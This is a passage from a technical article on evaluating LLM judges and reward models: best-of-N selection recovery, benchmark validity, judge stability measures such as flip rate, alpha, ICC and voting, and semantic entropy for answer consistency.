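The dataset also has a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the other four apart. This is the A6 effect on a large scale. A high recovery figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how bad the worst answers were.

Five other judges scored the answers to 500 of the prompts:

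| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Within prompts | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 25% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 58% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55% | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 61% | 19% |

For all five, recovery is within six points of the within-prompt correlation, as the idealised case predicts. Landesberg suggests that best-of-4 starts to be worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. This seems a reasonable rule of thumb, but the accompanying thresholds are rough. The correlation given for 25% recovery is 0.17, yet the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21%.

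The problem persisted on 512 mathematics problems with checkable answers, where the overall correlation was 0.38, the within-prompt correlation was 0.30 and recovery was 30%. The two correlations are closer here because most of the variance in correctness was within prompts. A model often solved a problem on one attempt and failed it on the next.

People who use best-of-N usually sample all the answers from one model, but Landesberg tested that setup on only 24 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B gave four answers to each, GPT-4.1 mini judged them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was just 2.2%, which is alarming but very imprecise. The margin of error was about 2 points on the 5,000 prompts, and would be about 30 points on 24 if it grows in the usual way as the sample shrinks. The within-prompt correlation was 0.29, and the data are compatible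 with a recovery of 29%. Low recovery is plausible here because answers from one model tend to resemble each other, but confirming it would take a much larger test.

### Where the reference labels came from

None of these results uses new human ratings. The labels in the main test are scores that came with the data, and Landesberg accepts them without explaining who or what produced them. They probably came from GPT-5, which supplied the reference labels for a similar dataset in Landesberg and Narayan (2025). *Causal Judge Evaluation* describes that dataset, which also starts from 5,000 Arena prompts and has the same five kinds of answers. The judge there was GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model than GPT-5.

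If the labels are the same, GPT-5.2's 69% measures its agreement with its predecessor, GPT-5, which is weak evidence about human preference. It would also be odd for GPT-5 to agree with its own labels at only 0.47 when GPT-5.2 agrees with them at 0.87, especially since GPT-5 recovered 80% with the same kind of separate scoring in a later test on 40 prompts. The small sample can't easily explain the difference from 21%.

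One possible explanation is that the scores in the main test came from GPT-4.1 nano rather than GPT-5. In a separate test, Landesberg found that nano's scores correlated with GPT-5.2's labels at 0.49 overall and 0.29 within prompts, close to the 0.47 and 0.27 in the main test. This is a guess from the published numbers, and having GPT-5 rescore a few hundred of the released answers would settle it. Every judge in the study shows a gap between the two correlations, so the gap is real whichever model gave the scores, but the 21% may not be a fair measure of GPT-5.

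### Whether pairwise judging picks better

If a judge ties good answers because it scores them separately, asking it to compare them directly should help. Landesberg tried this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. The tie rate fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery in best-of-2 rose from 21% to 61%. Some pairs had tied under separate scoring even though their labels differed. When the pairwise judge gave a verdict on these, it picked the better answer 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose with the gap between the labels, from 66% for small gaps to 94% for large ones.

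Both recovery figures are somewhat too high because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer. The uncertainty about which model was the judge is a more serious problem. If GPT-4.1 nano gave the separate scores and GPT-5 made the comparisons, part of the increase from 21% to 61% would come from using a better judge.

Choosing among four answers instead of two requires a way to combine the pairwise verdicts. A simple method is the Borda count, which ranks answers by how many comparisons each wins. With it, recovery in best-of-4 was 51%, compared with 21% when each answer was scored separately. However, only 0.02% of the prompts (about one prompt) had verdicts for all six pairs. For the rest, the count used whichever comparisons were available.

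Landesberg then ran a stricter test in which the same judge scored four answers to each prompt separately and also compared all six pairs. A third version simulated pairwise judging with only four comparisons per prompt, to match the number of judgments in separate scoring.

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six pairs | Four pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26% | 12% | 15% |
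| GPT-5 | 40 | 80% | 69% | 73% |

Pairwise judging no longer had an advantage, and comparing all six pairs used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are too small to show that pairwise judging is worse. Recovery was also higher with four comparisons than with six, which is suspicious because dropping information shouldn't help. The test made only one call per pair, so it couldn't correct for the order of the answers. Judging each pair in both orders would double the tokens used.

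Pairwise judging has had one large success, in best-of-2, but has not yet succeeded in a controlled best-of-4 test. It is still worth trying when a judge gives most answers the same score. A good trial would use the same judge for both formats, several hundred prompts, and the number of answers per prompt planned for real use.

### Whether a benchmark score predicts selection

Few teams run such a test themselves. They pick a reward model or judge with a high benchmark score, which usually means high accuracy at choosing the better answer in a pair. In the idealised case that would be enough. If a score has a within-prompt correlation of $\rho$ with quality, its accuracy on random pairs of answers to the same prompt is

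$$a = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

Since recovery equals $\rho$, accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% correspond to recoveries of 31%, 59% and 81%. These figures hold only if the answers in a benchmark pair are as hard to tell apart as those in the candidate pool, but benchmark builders often pair a good answer with a clearly flawed one.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how a reward model's accuracy relates to the gain from using it. They trained ten reward models on data in which they had flipped different shares of the preference labels, then treated each model in turn as the "true" one and the other nine as proxies. For each pair, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and its recovery, which is the gain from best-of-N selection with the proxy as a share of the gain with the true model. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75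 with recovery and 0.64 with the equivalent figure for reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes gave quite different results.

For maths prompts, the gain from selection had a rank correlation of 0.61 with benchmark accuracy on maths, but of only 0.24 to 0.34 with benchmark accuracy on chat, code or safety. Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two predicted the results of selection slightly better (the rank correlation rose from 0.635 to 0.656). The conditions were artificial, though, because all ten reward models started from the same language model and differed mainly in random label noise, whereas real reward models also have systematic biases, such as a bias towards long answers.

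Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark from the same year, used real votes. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes how nine reward models each chose from 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and how the researchers trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each set of choices. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes between the trained copies. A reward model's accuracy on human-labelled pairs best predicted these votes, with a correlation of up to 0.80. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.96. How well a reward model ranked whole language models barely predicted the votes.

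On hard prompts, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, one of the nine, ranked 20 language models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but its accuracy on individual pairs of answers was 56.6%, the lowest of all the scorers listed. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably prefers the longer answer, reached 59.8%. Ranking models involves averaging over thousands of answers, which cancels random errors, but choosing between answers to one prompt does not. The copy of Llama trained on this reward model's choices was no better than the original.

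The benchmark's paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), also reports that among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results of training. In *RM-Bench* (2024), by contrast, reward models that scored higher on the benchmark also gave larger best-of-N gains on code and maths.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) comes closer to testing selection, because a reward model has to pick one good answer over three bad ones. Its scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-N results on other tasks, including maths, code and factual questions. The correlation was weaker for precise instruction-following and for questions about obscure facts. The 0.87 is good evidence that the benchmark can separate strong reward models from weak ones, but weaker evidence that it can separate two strong ones, because a few weak models can produce a high correlation, just as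 A6 does. The negative result for the original RewardBench concerned only top models, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

A high score on RewardBench 2 also doesn't mean high recovery elsewhere. Landesberg measured 87% recovery on 300 of its prompts and 32% on the mathematics problems, using the same procedure. Most of the tasks behind the 0.87 have answers that a program can check, and nobody has shown that that figure applies to a task like writing a metaphor about time.

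Accuracy always looks worse when there are more answers to choose from, because guessing is less likely to be right. In Zhou and Li's test of style preferences, the best reward model scored the right answer higher in 70% of pairs but ranked it first among four only 49% of the time. Guessing would get 50% and 25%, so some of the drop is inevitable. The researchers conclude that accuracy on pairs doesn't necessarily carry over to selection, but their own results suggest that the two measures are closely related, since the eleven models in their main comparison rank in exactly the same order on both. It is still unknown whether that order would hold for other prompts and for answers that people wrote or rated.

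*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports a similar drop for judges of research agents, which are AI systems that search for sources and write long reports. The researchers took records of an agent's work, planted one error in each copy, and had 14 judges score the original and the altered version. The best judges scored the original higher in 46% of cases with a reasoning error, 55% with an error in using tools and 48% with an error in the final report. These figures are low partly because a tie counts as a failure, and judges can easily give the same score to two long records that differ in one step. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the relevant step instead of the whole record, its success rate on reasoning errors rose from 37% to 56%.

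Accuracy fell further when the judges had to pick the original from a group with four to seven altered copies, especially when judging the agent's working steps rather than its report. Again, part of the drop is expected because a random guess is less likely to be right in a larger group. The labels are also narrower than human preference, because a reader may not mind a planted error and may dislike a report that has none.

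Even the right kind of accuracy may be a poor guide to how well a reward model works for training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared 13 reward models by how much a language model improved when trained on their scores, and found that ordinary accuracy had a limited correlation with the improvement. Versions of accuracy that account for the harm from each error predicted the improvement better. Best-of-N is simpler because the language model doesn't change, but not every error matters there either, only those that give the wrong answer the highest score.

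### Running the test with human ratings

Benchmarks can narrow the choice of reward model to a few candidates. To find out how well one of them picks the best answer, a researcher needs human ratings of several answers to each prompt, sampled the way the final system will sample them.

Noise in those ratings makes a good proxy look worse than it is, because it inflates the gap between the highest average rating and the mean, and recovery divides by that gap. Suppose five answers are equally good and 25 people rate each one, so that each average has a chance error of about 0.2 points. The highest average will then be about 0.23 points above the mean of the five by chance alone. In the example, the thief metaphor is 0.28 points above the mean of the five good metaphors, so most of that gap could be noise.

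Splitting the raters into two halves avoids this. The researcher uses one half's ratings to pick the best answer and the other half's to measure how good it is, then swaps the halves and averages the results. The answer picked this way won't always be the best one, so the method errs slightly in the proxy's favor.

The number of prompts matters more than it does for an ordinary correlation, because each prompt supplies only one choice. Given the margin of error of 2.2 points on 5,000 prompts, a margin of 10 points requires about 240 prompts, and a margin of 5 points requires almost 1,000. With four answers per prompt and 25 raters per answer, even 240 prompts need 24,000 ratings. Infinity-Chat is well suited to measuring within-prompt correlation because it has ratings for 15 answers to each prompt. But it has only 50 prompts, so an estimate of recovery from it would probably have a margin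 of error of about 20 points.

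## Repeating the judgement to see how stable the judge is

AI judges are noisy, like human raters. A judge may prefer one answer on the first call and the other on the next, so the answer that best-of-N keeps depends partly on chance. Repeating the judgement measures this noise without new human ratings. Varying details that shouldn't matter between calls, such as which answer comes first, also shows how much the verdicts depend on them.

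### Changing one thing at a time

The researcher first saves the answers, because generating new ones each round would add variation that doesn't come from the judge. The judge then evaluates the same answers several times, and each round changes at most one part of the set-up.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a changed verdict can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a plain repeat) | Order, instructions, judge | Chance |
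| The order of the two answers | Instructions, judge | Order effects and chance |
| The wording of the instructions | Order, judge | Sensitivity to wording and chance |
| The judge | Order, instructions | Differences between judges and chance |

Chance affects every row because each new call is also a new random draw. If 10% of verdicts change on a plain repeat and 12% change when the answers swap places, the order probably has little effect. Each repeat also has to generate a new verdict. Some systems store responses and return the stored copy when a request is repeated, which would make any judge look perfectly stable.

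A reward model that outputs a single number needs a different test, because it draws nothing at random and gives the same score each time, apart from tiny rounding differences that matter only when two answers' scores are almost equal. One can test its stability by paraphrasing the prompt or the answers and checking whether the same answer still scores highest. People need to check that each paraphrase is as good as the original, since a lower score for a clumsier sentence isn't a fault. The experiments below all tested prompted judges, and their results don't carry over to reward models.

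### Flip rate, alpha and intraclass correlation

Suppose a judge compares A1 with A5 ten times and picks A1 eight times. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines the flip rate as the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one:

$$\text{FR} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

If ten calls to a judge split 8 to 2, a flip rate defined as the share of calls that differ from the majority verdict is 20%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) uses the same name for the share of pairs of calls that disagree. Ten calls make 45 pairs, of which 8 × 2 = 16 disagree, so this flip rate is 36%. Flip rates from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition.

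Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. It is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between repeats of the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from the whole set. For example, a judge might go through the 15 pairs of metaphors twice and repeat its verdict on 12 of them, which makes $D_o$ 0.20. If 17 of the 30 verdicts favor the first answer and 13 the second, two random verdicts differ with probability $2 \times 17 \times 13 / (30 \times 29) = 0.51$, and alpha is 0.61. If 27 of the 30 verdicts favor the first answer, $D_e$ is only 0.19 and alpha is −0.07. The judge still repeats itself 80% of the time, but a judge that nearly always says "first" would do that anyway. By a convention that *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, cites, an alpha above 0.67 is acceptable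 and one above 0.80 is good.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from repeated scoring of the same answer:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}$$

Suppose a judge's long-run average scores for A1 to A6 are 85, 84, 86, 83, 87 and 40, and repeated scores for each answer have a standard deviation of 3 points. The ICC is then 339.5/(339.5 + 9), or 0.97. Without A6, the ICC falls to 2.5/(2.5 + 9), or 0.22, although the judge is just as noisy.

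The muddled metaphor thus distorts this measure, as it did the correlation with human ratings. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives a similar warning about a reliability coefficient of 0.52, which a scorer that made no errors would also have got on the same answers. Reporting the standard deviation of repeated scores next to the ICC helps, because the standard deviation doesn't depend on how bad the worst answer was.

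### How often verdicts change

Yagubyan had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, compare two good answers to each of 29 tasks. Each judge made every comparison 50 times at a temperature of 1. The flip rate averaged 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of the tasks had flip rates above 20%. The highest flip rate was 56%, which means the most common verdict got only 44% of the votes. This was possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

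These flip rates reflect the order of the answers as well as chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the order between repeats. A judge that always picked the first answer would have a flip rate near 50% in this design, but 0% if the order stayed fixed. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, so ordinary pairs might give lower flip rates.

The same judges scored each answer separately 50 times, on a scale of 1 to 10. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1 mini, and repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. The average score was 9.3 for one set of answers and 9.4 for the other. When scores are this close to the top of the scale, they can't differ much between answers, which tends to lower the ICC even for a fairly steady judge.

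Haldar and Hockenmaier tested Llama 3.1 70B, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 32B as judges. Over three runs on MT-Bench, a set of two-part chatbot conversations, their alphas were 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Human raters had an alpha of 0.48 on the same conversations, so Llama's three runs agreed with one another less than the human raters did. The judges were steadier on a simpler task, deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source, where the alphas were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79.

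All of these judges are small or old. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested newer ones, including models from as late as March 2026. They ran 17 judges at temperature 0, three to five times per pair and in both orders, without reusing stored responses. The pairs came from MT-Bench and JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs each have an objectively correct answer. The estimates in the third column below are double the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's own majority verdict.

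| Judge | Alpha over repeats, MT-Bench | Repeats that disagree (estimate) | Verdicts that change with order, MT-Bench | Same, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 7% | 11% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.92 | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.89 | 11% | 18% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 1% | 12% | 22% |
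| Qwen 3 8B | 0.99 | 1% | 19% | 37% |

These alphas are far higher than Haldar and Hockenmaier's. Better models can explain only part of the difference, since Qwen 3 8B, the smallest judge in the study, has the highest alpha. Temperature 0 probably explains much of it. The researchers also switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so judges that reason at length before deciding may behave differently.

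Temperature 0 didn't completely remove the noise in any of these tests. *MÖVE* reports that GPT-4o mini's scores still varied between runs when the random seed was also fixed. Ayyagari studied this remaining noise by running four judges ten times each on three standard benchmarks, two of which ask the judge to compare answers. On both of those, Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that disagreed, was about 5%. On one of them, Arena-Hard, its verdict was the same in all ten runs for 87.5% of the comparisons. For the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

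This noise mostly averaged out when Ayyagari ranked ten language models by their results on 500 or 805 prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. Best-of-N chooses separately for each prompt, so averaging across prompts doesn't reduce the noise in each choice.

A flip rate from a paper may not apply to a new set of answers. In Ayyagari's main test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a flip rate of 0.13% when it compared ten models' answers with those of an old version of GPT-4. In a pilot with two closely related Gemini models, its flip rate was 2.9%. Norman and colleagues' figures for the same judge imply that roughly 7% of its repeats disagreed. Easier comparisons in the main test probably explain part of the difference. Ayyagari also couldn't rule out that the provider sometimes returned stored responses, which would make the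 0.13% too low. For best-of-N, the pairs to test are answers from the same candidate pool, which tend to be close.

### The order of the answers

Norman and colleagues' table shows that repeating a judgement with the answers in the same order isn't enough to test a judge's stability. Qwen 3 8B almost never changed its verdict on such a repeat, but swapping the answers changed 19% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 37% on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the same pattern. For Claude Opus 4.6, a swap changed no more verdicts than a repeat did, so there's no sign of an order effect.

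Researchers often summarise order effects as position bias, which is how far the first answer's share of wins departs from 50%. This can miss much of the effect, because a preference for the first answer on some prompts may cancel a preference for the second on others. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 2 percentage points, yet swapping the order changed 18% of its verdicts. Based on its repeated judgements, perhaps 11 of those 18 points were chance, which leaves about 7 that the position bias doesn't show.

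Order effects can be larger when the wrong answer is deceptive. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested judges on LLMBar, a benchmark built to mislead them. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the tiny Qwen3 1.7B and 12% to 15% from several MiniMax models.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, answer A won the majority on 21 of 29 tasks, which Yagubyan reports as a strong position bias. The order of the answers probably wasn't the cause, because if the study shuffled it as described, a judge could reach a flip rate of 4% only by following the answers rather than their positions. GPT-4o mini had written every answer A, so it may have preferred its own style.

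Judging each pair of responses in both orders and counting a win only if the two verdicts agree cancels a constant bias towards one position. It also turns many close comparisons into ties, which best-of-N then has to break at random or with more judge calls.

### New instructions and new judges

Yagubyan tested the effect of wording by writing a second set of instructions with the same meaning and trying both sets on ten tasks, with 20 votes for each. Across two judges and ten tasks, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. Some of those changes were probably due to chance, because a majority of 20 votes is itself unstable when the judge is nearly evenly split. A fairer test would compare the change between wordings with the change between two batches of votes under the same wording.

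Changing the judge made about as much difference. The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 22 of 29 tasks, although both models came from the same company.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested both kinds of change on a much larger scale. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the main data. Twelve judges each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays three times, on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Rewording the Portuguese scoring instructions left the judges in almost the same order from harshest to most lenient, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Rewording the English instructions changed the order more, with a rank correlation of only 0.56.

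Newer versions of a judge gave quite different scores from older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than the original Nova Lite. A provider also withdrew one judge partway through the study. A project that runs for months should record the exact version of the judge and score all the answers to a prompt with the same version.

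### What voting buys

Taking the majority of several votes reduces chance variation. If a judge favors one answer with probability $q$ on each call and never declares a tie, an odd number $K$ of independent votes returns that verdict with probability

$$P = \sum_{j > K/2} \binom{K}{j} q^j (1-q)^{K-j}$$

| Votes | Judge favors one answer 60% of the time | Judge favors one answer 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
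| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 51 | 0.93 | above 0.99 |

Taking three votes helps a good deal when the judge usually gives the same verdict, but if its verdicts split almost evenly, even 11 votes leave a one-in-four chance of a majority for the less likely verdict. Yagubyan found the same pattern by drawing smaller samples from the 50 votes. On average, the majority of 11 votes matched the 50-vote majority 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable tasks, it took 15 votes to reach 90% agreement, and 50 weren't enough for 95%.

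For the six metaphors, 11 votes on each of the 15 pairs would take 165 calls. Starting with one vote in each order and adding more only where the two conflict takes fewer calls. Even then, the closest pairs use the most votes, and they are often the pairs where the choice matters least, because the judge's votes barely favour either answer.

When a judge scores each answer separately, one averages the repeated scores instead of taking a majority vote. Averaging also breaks some of the ties that make pointwise judges poor at selection. It can raise the within-prompt correlation with human ratings by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{\text{ICC}}$, where the ICC is calculated across answers to the same prompt. If that ICC were 0.6, unlimited repeats would raise a correlation of 0.27, the figure in Landesberg's main test, to 0.35. By the earlier rule of thumb, recovery would rise by a similar amount,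 which would be useful but would leave most of the gap.

The formula for voting gives the chance of getting the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. In the running example, people rate the thief above A1. If a judge prefers A1 80% of the time, one vote gives the wrong verdict with probability 0.80, and 11 votes give it with probability 0.99.

Voting can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on how the errors are spread. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that when judges checked summaries, the majority vote of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than a single run. They also report that turning off random sampling lowered the judges' accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than the ordinary variation between runs.

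Yang and colleagues found almost no gain from voting. They used the intraclass correlation (ICC) of right and wrong votes to measure how strongly a judge's errors on the same question are correlated. An ICC of 1 means the judge is either always right or always wrong on any given question. On LLMBar, the ICC was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges, even at a temperature of 0.7.

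To predict the accuracy of a vote, they let the chance of a correct verdict vary from question to question. If the judge's average accuracy is $p$ and its errors have a correlation of $\rho$, that chance follows a beta distribution,

$$q \sim \text{Beta}\big(ps,\ (1-p)s\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

When $\rho$ is high, most values of $q$ lie close to 0 or 1, so the judge mostly repeats its verdicts and voting changes few of them. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right 84% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.9 it would stay at 70%. On LLMBar, the median error of the predictions was 7.8 percentage points when they assumed independent votes and 0.8 when they accounted for the correlation. Five votes raised the measured accuracy of Qwen3 1.7B only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

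### Why a stable judge can still be wrong

Repeating a judgement removes random error but leaves bias, meaning any error that recurs on every call. In Sunkavalli's audit, nine of the twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single call, and the other three needed two. Yet they differed by up to 219 points in how harshly they scored the Portuguese essays. Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so the correlations did not reveal this difference.

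Two trained people had scored each English essay, so Sunkavalli could compare the judges with a second human rater. Even with three calls averaged, the best judge came closer to the human scores than that rater did on only one of four sets of essays.

Tiwari's two local judges repeated their scores almost perfectly but correlated only weakly with human ratings, at 0.16 and 0.13 on writing tasks. Both also scored answers too high. On a scale of 0 to 100, Llama 3 8B was too high by 23 points on average and Qwen2.5 7B by 10. Llama was the more repeatable judge but the less accurate one.

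Temperature 0 can make a judge look more reliable than it is. A judge that would favor the river 55% of the time under random sampling may return the river on every call at temperature 0. In Sunkavalli's study, the temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeats, depending on the judge. Lowering it to 0 made the scores steadier but moved the average by no more than 9 points out of 1,000, so the harsh judges still gave low scores. A few repeats at a higher temperature can show which verdicts are close, even if the final scoring runs at 0.

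Harshness alone does no damage in best-of-N, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Selection suffers from a different kind of bias, in which a judge consistently overrates particular answers. Sunkavalli's breakdown of the variance in scores separates the two:

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same topic | 56.7% |
| Overall harshness of the judge | 16.7% |
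| A judge's consistent disagreement about particular essays | 14.3% |
| Chance between repeats | 7.8% |
| Differences between topics | 3.5% |
| A judge's harshness on particular topics | 1.0% |

Repeated calls to the same judge reduce only the 7.8%. A panel of different judges also reduces the 14.3%, if every judge scores every essay. For essays on one topic, these variances imply that a single call has a reliability of 0.72, where 1 means the scores reflect only what the judges have in common. Three calls to the same judge raise this to 0.77, and one call to each of three judges raises it to 0.88.

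Judges can agree with each other and still share the same errors. Tiwari's two judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, well above either one's correlation with people. Yang and colleagues found that panels of different models gained less from voting than they would have if the models' errors had been independent.

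## Measuring how consistent the answers are

A model's answers to one prompt can be consistent in what they mean or in how good they are. The five sensible metaphors in the example are consistent in quality but not in content. The reverse also happens. A model might compare time to a river in all fifty answers but write only half of them well.

### Counting the answers that mean the same thing

Measures of content start by grouping answers that mean the same thing. The six metaphors form four groups: the three rivers, the weaver, the thief and the muddled one.

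The simplest measure is the share of the most common answer, here 3 of 6. It ignores everything outside the largest group. Pairwise agreement, which is the chance that two answers drawn from the pool have the same meaning, uses all the groups. If group $c$ contains $n_c$ of the $n$ answers, it is

$$A = \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Only the three rivers match one another, so 3 of the 15 pairs agree. A third option is to use the entropy formula applied to the human ratings, but replace each rating's share of the raters with each group's share of the answers.

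| Candidate pool | Most common answer | Pairwise agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six rivers | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |
| Three rivers, three weavers | 50% | 40% | 1.00 bits |
| Three rivers, weaver, thief, muddled | 50% | 20% | 1.79 bits |

### Semantic entropy

Entropy over meanings is called semantic entropy. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it into a test for made-up answers. They sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1, then used another language model to check whether one answer entailed (logically implied) another, given the question. Two answers belonged to the same group if each entailed the other. To make fewer calls to the checking model, they compared each new answer only with the first member of each existing group.

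The last step adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group, rescales them to sum to 1, and computes

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x) \log p(c \mid x)$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of meaning $c$ for prompt $x$. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. The discrete version simply counts answers, as the table does, and it worked about as well.

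Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had higher semantic entropy than a right one 79% of the time. For entropy computed from the exact wording, the figure was 69%, because that measure counts "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. Low semantic entropy doesn't show that an answer is correct, since a model that learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. The researchers don't claim that their method catches such errors.

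Two-way entailment is also a strict test of sameness. In one of their examples, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", although either would probably have satisfied the person asking. It would work even less well on metaphors. "Time is a river that carries us to the sea" implies "Time is a river", but the reverse isn't true, so the two would count as different meanings.

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that this comparison is the weak step, and that researchers have put too much effort into the formula that follows it. An entailment model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers with very different lengths. An embedding model, which compares texts by overall resemblance, gave 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other on the key fact. Using a model trained for this comparison improved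 the detection of wrong answers in 120 of 126 settings. The training assumed that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing, which is reasonable when the question asks for a capital city but not when it asks for a metaphor.

Measured entropy also tends to be too low when there are few samples, because even ten answers often miss the rarer meanings. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If $f_1$ meanings appear exactly once among $n$ answers, the estimated chance that the next answer has a meaning already seen is $1 - f_1/n$. Dividing the number of observed meanings by this chance gives an estimate of the total number of meanings. Three of the four meanings in the example appear once, so the chance is 0.5 and the estimated total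 is 8. A matching correction raises the entropy from 1.79 to 2.81 bits. Six answers are too few to trust either number, but the size of the correction shows how uncertain the 1.79 was.

In tests with five small models and four sets of questions, McCabe and colleagues' version of the correction brought ten-sample estimates closer to a 100-sample benchmark every time. It more than halved the mean squared error on biomedical questions. Pairwise agreement needs no such correction because the formula above is right on average for any sample of two or more answers, so it is the safer choice when comparing models using small or unequal samples.

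### How much the quality varies

The usual measure of uneven quality is the standard deviation of the ratings or scores within a prompt. For the six metaphors it is 0.72 rating points, or 0.19 without the muddled one. A standard deviation doesn't show whether the unusual answer was very good or very bad, so it helps to also report the worst of $k$, the average rating of the worst answer in a set of $k$. If a user draws three of the six metaphors at random, the worst has an average rating of 2.88 and the best 3.98, compared with 3.53 for a single draw. The worst of $k$ matters most for safety. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses it to model an attacker who samples repeatedly until the model gives a harmful answer.

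Noise in the judge makes quality look less consistent than it is. Suppose a judge scores each answer $K$ times. An answer's average score equals its long-run average plus leftover noise, and averaging $K$ independent scores divides the variance of the noise by $K$. The variance between the answers' averages is therefore

$$V = \sigma_A^2 + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{K}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between the answers themselves and $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance between repeated scores of one answer. If each answer has 5 scores, the variance between the averages is 0.50 and the variance between repeats is 0.40, then the answers themselves account for 0.50 − 0.40/5 = 0.42. With one score per answer, the observed variance would have been about 0.82, and almost half of it would have come from the judge.

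This subtraction can give a negative number on a single prompt, since both variances are estimates. It is best to average the results over many prompts and keep the negative ones, because setting them to zero first would push the average up.

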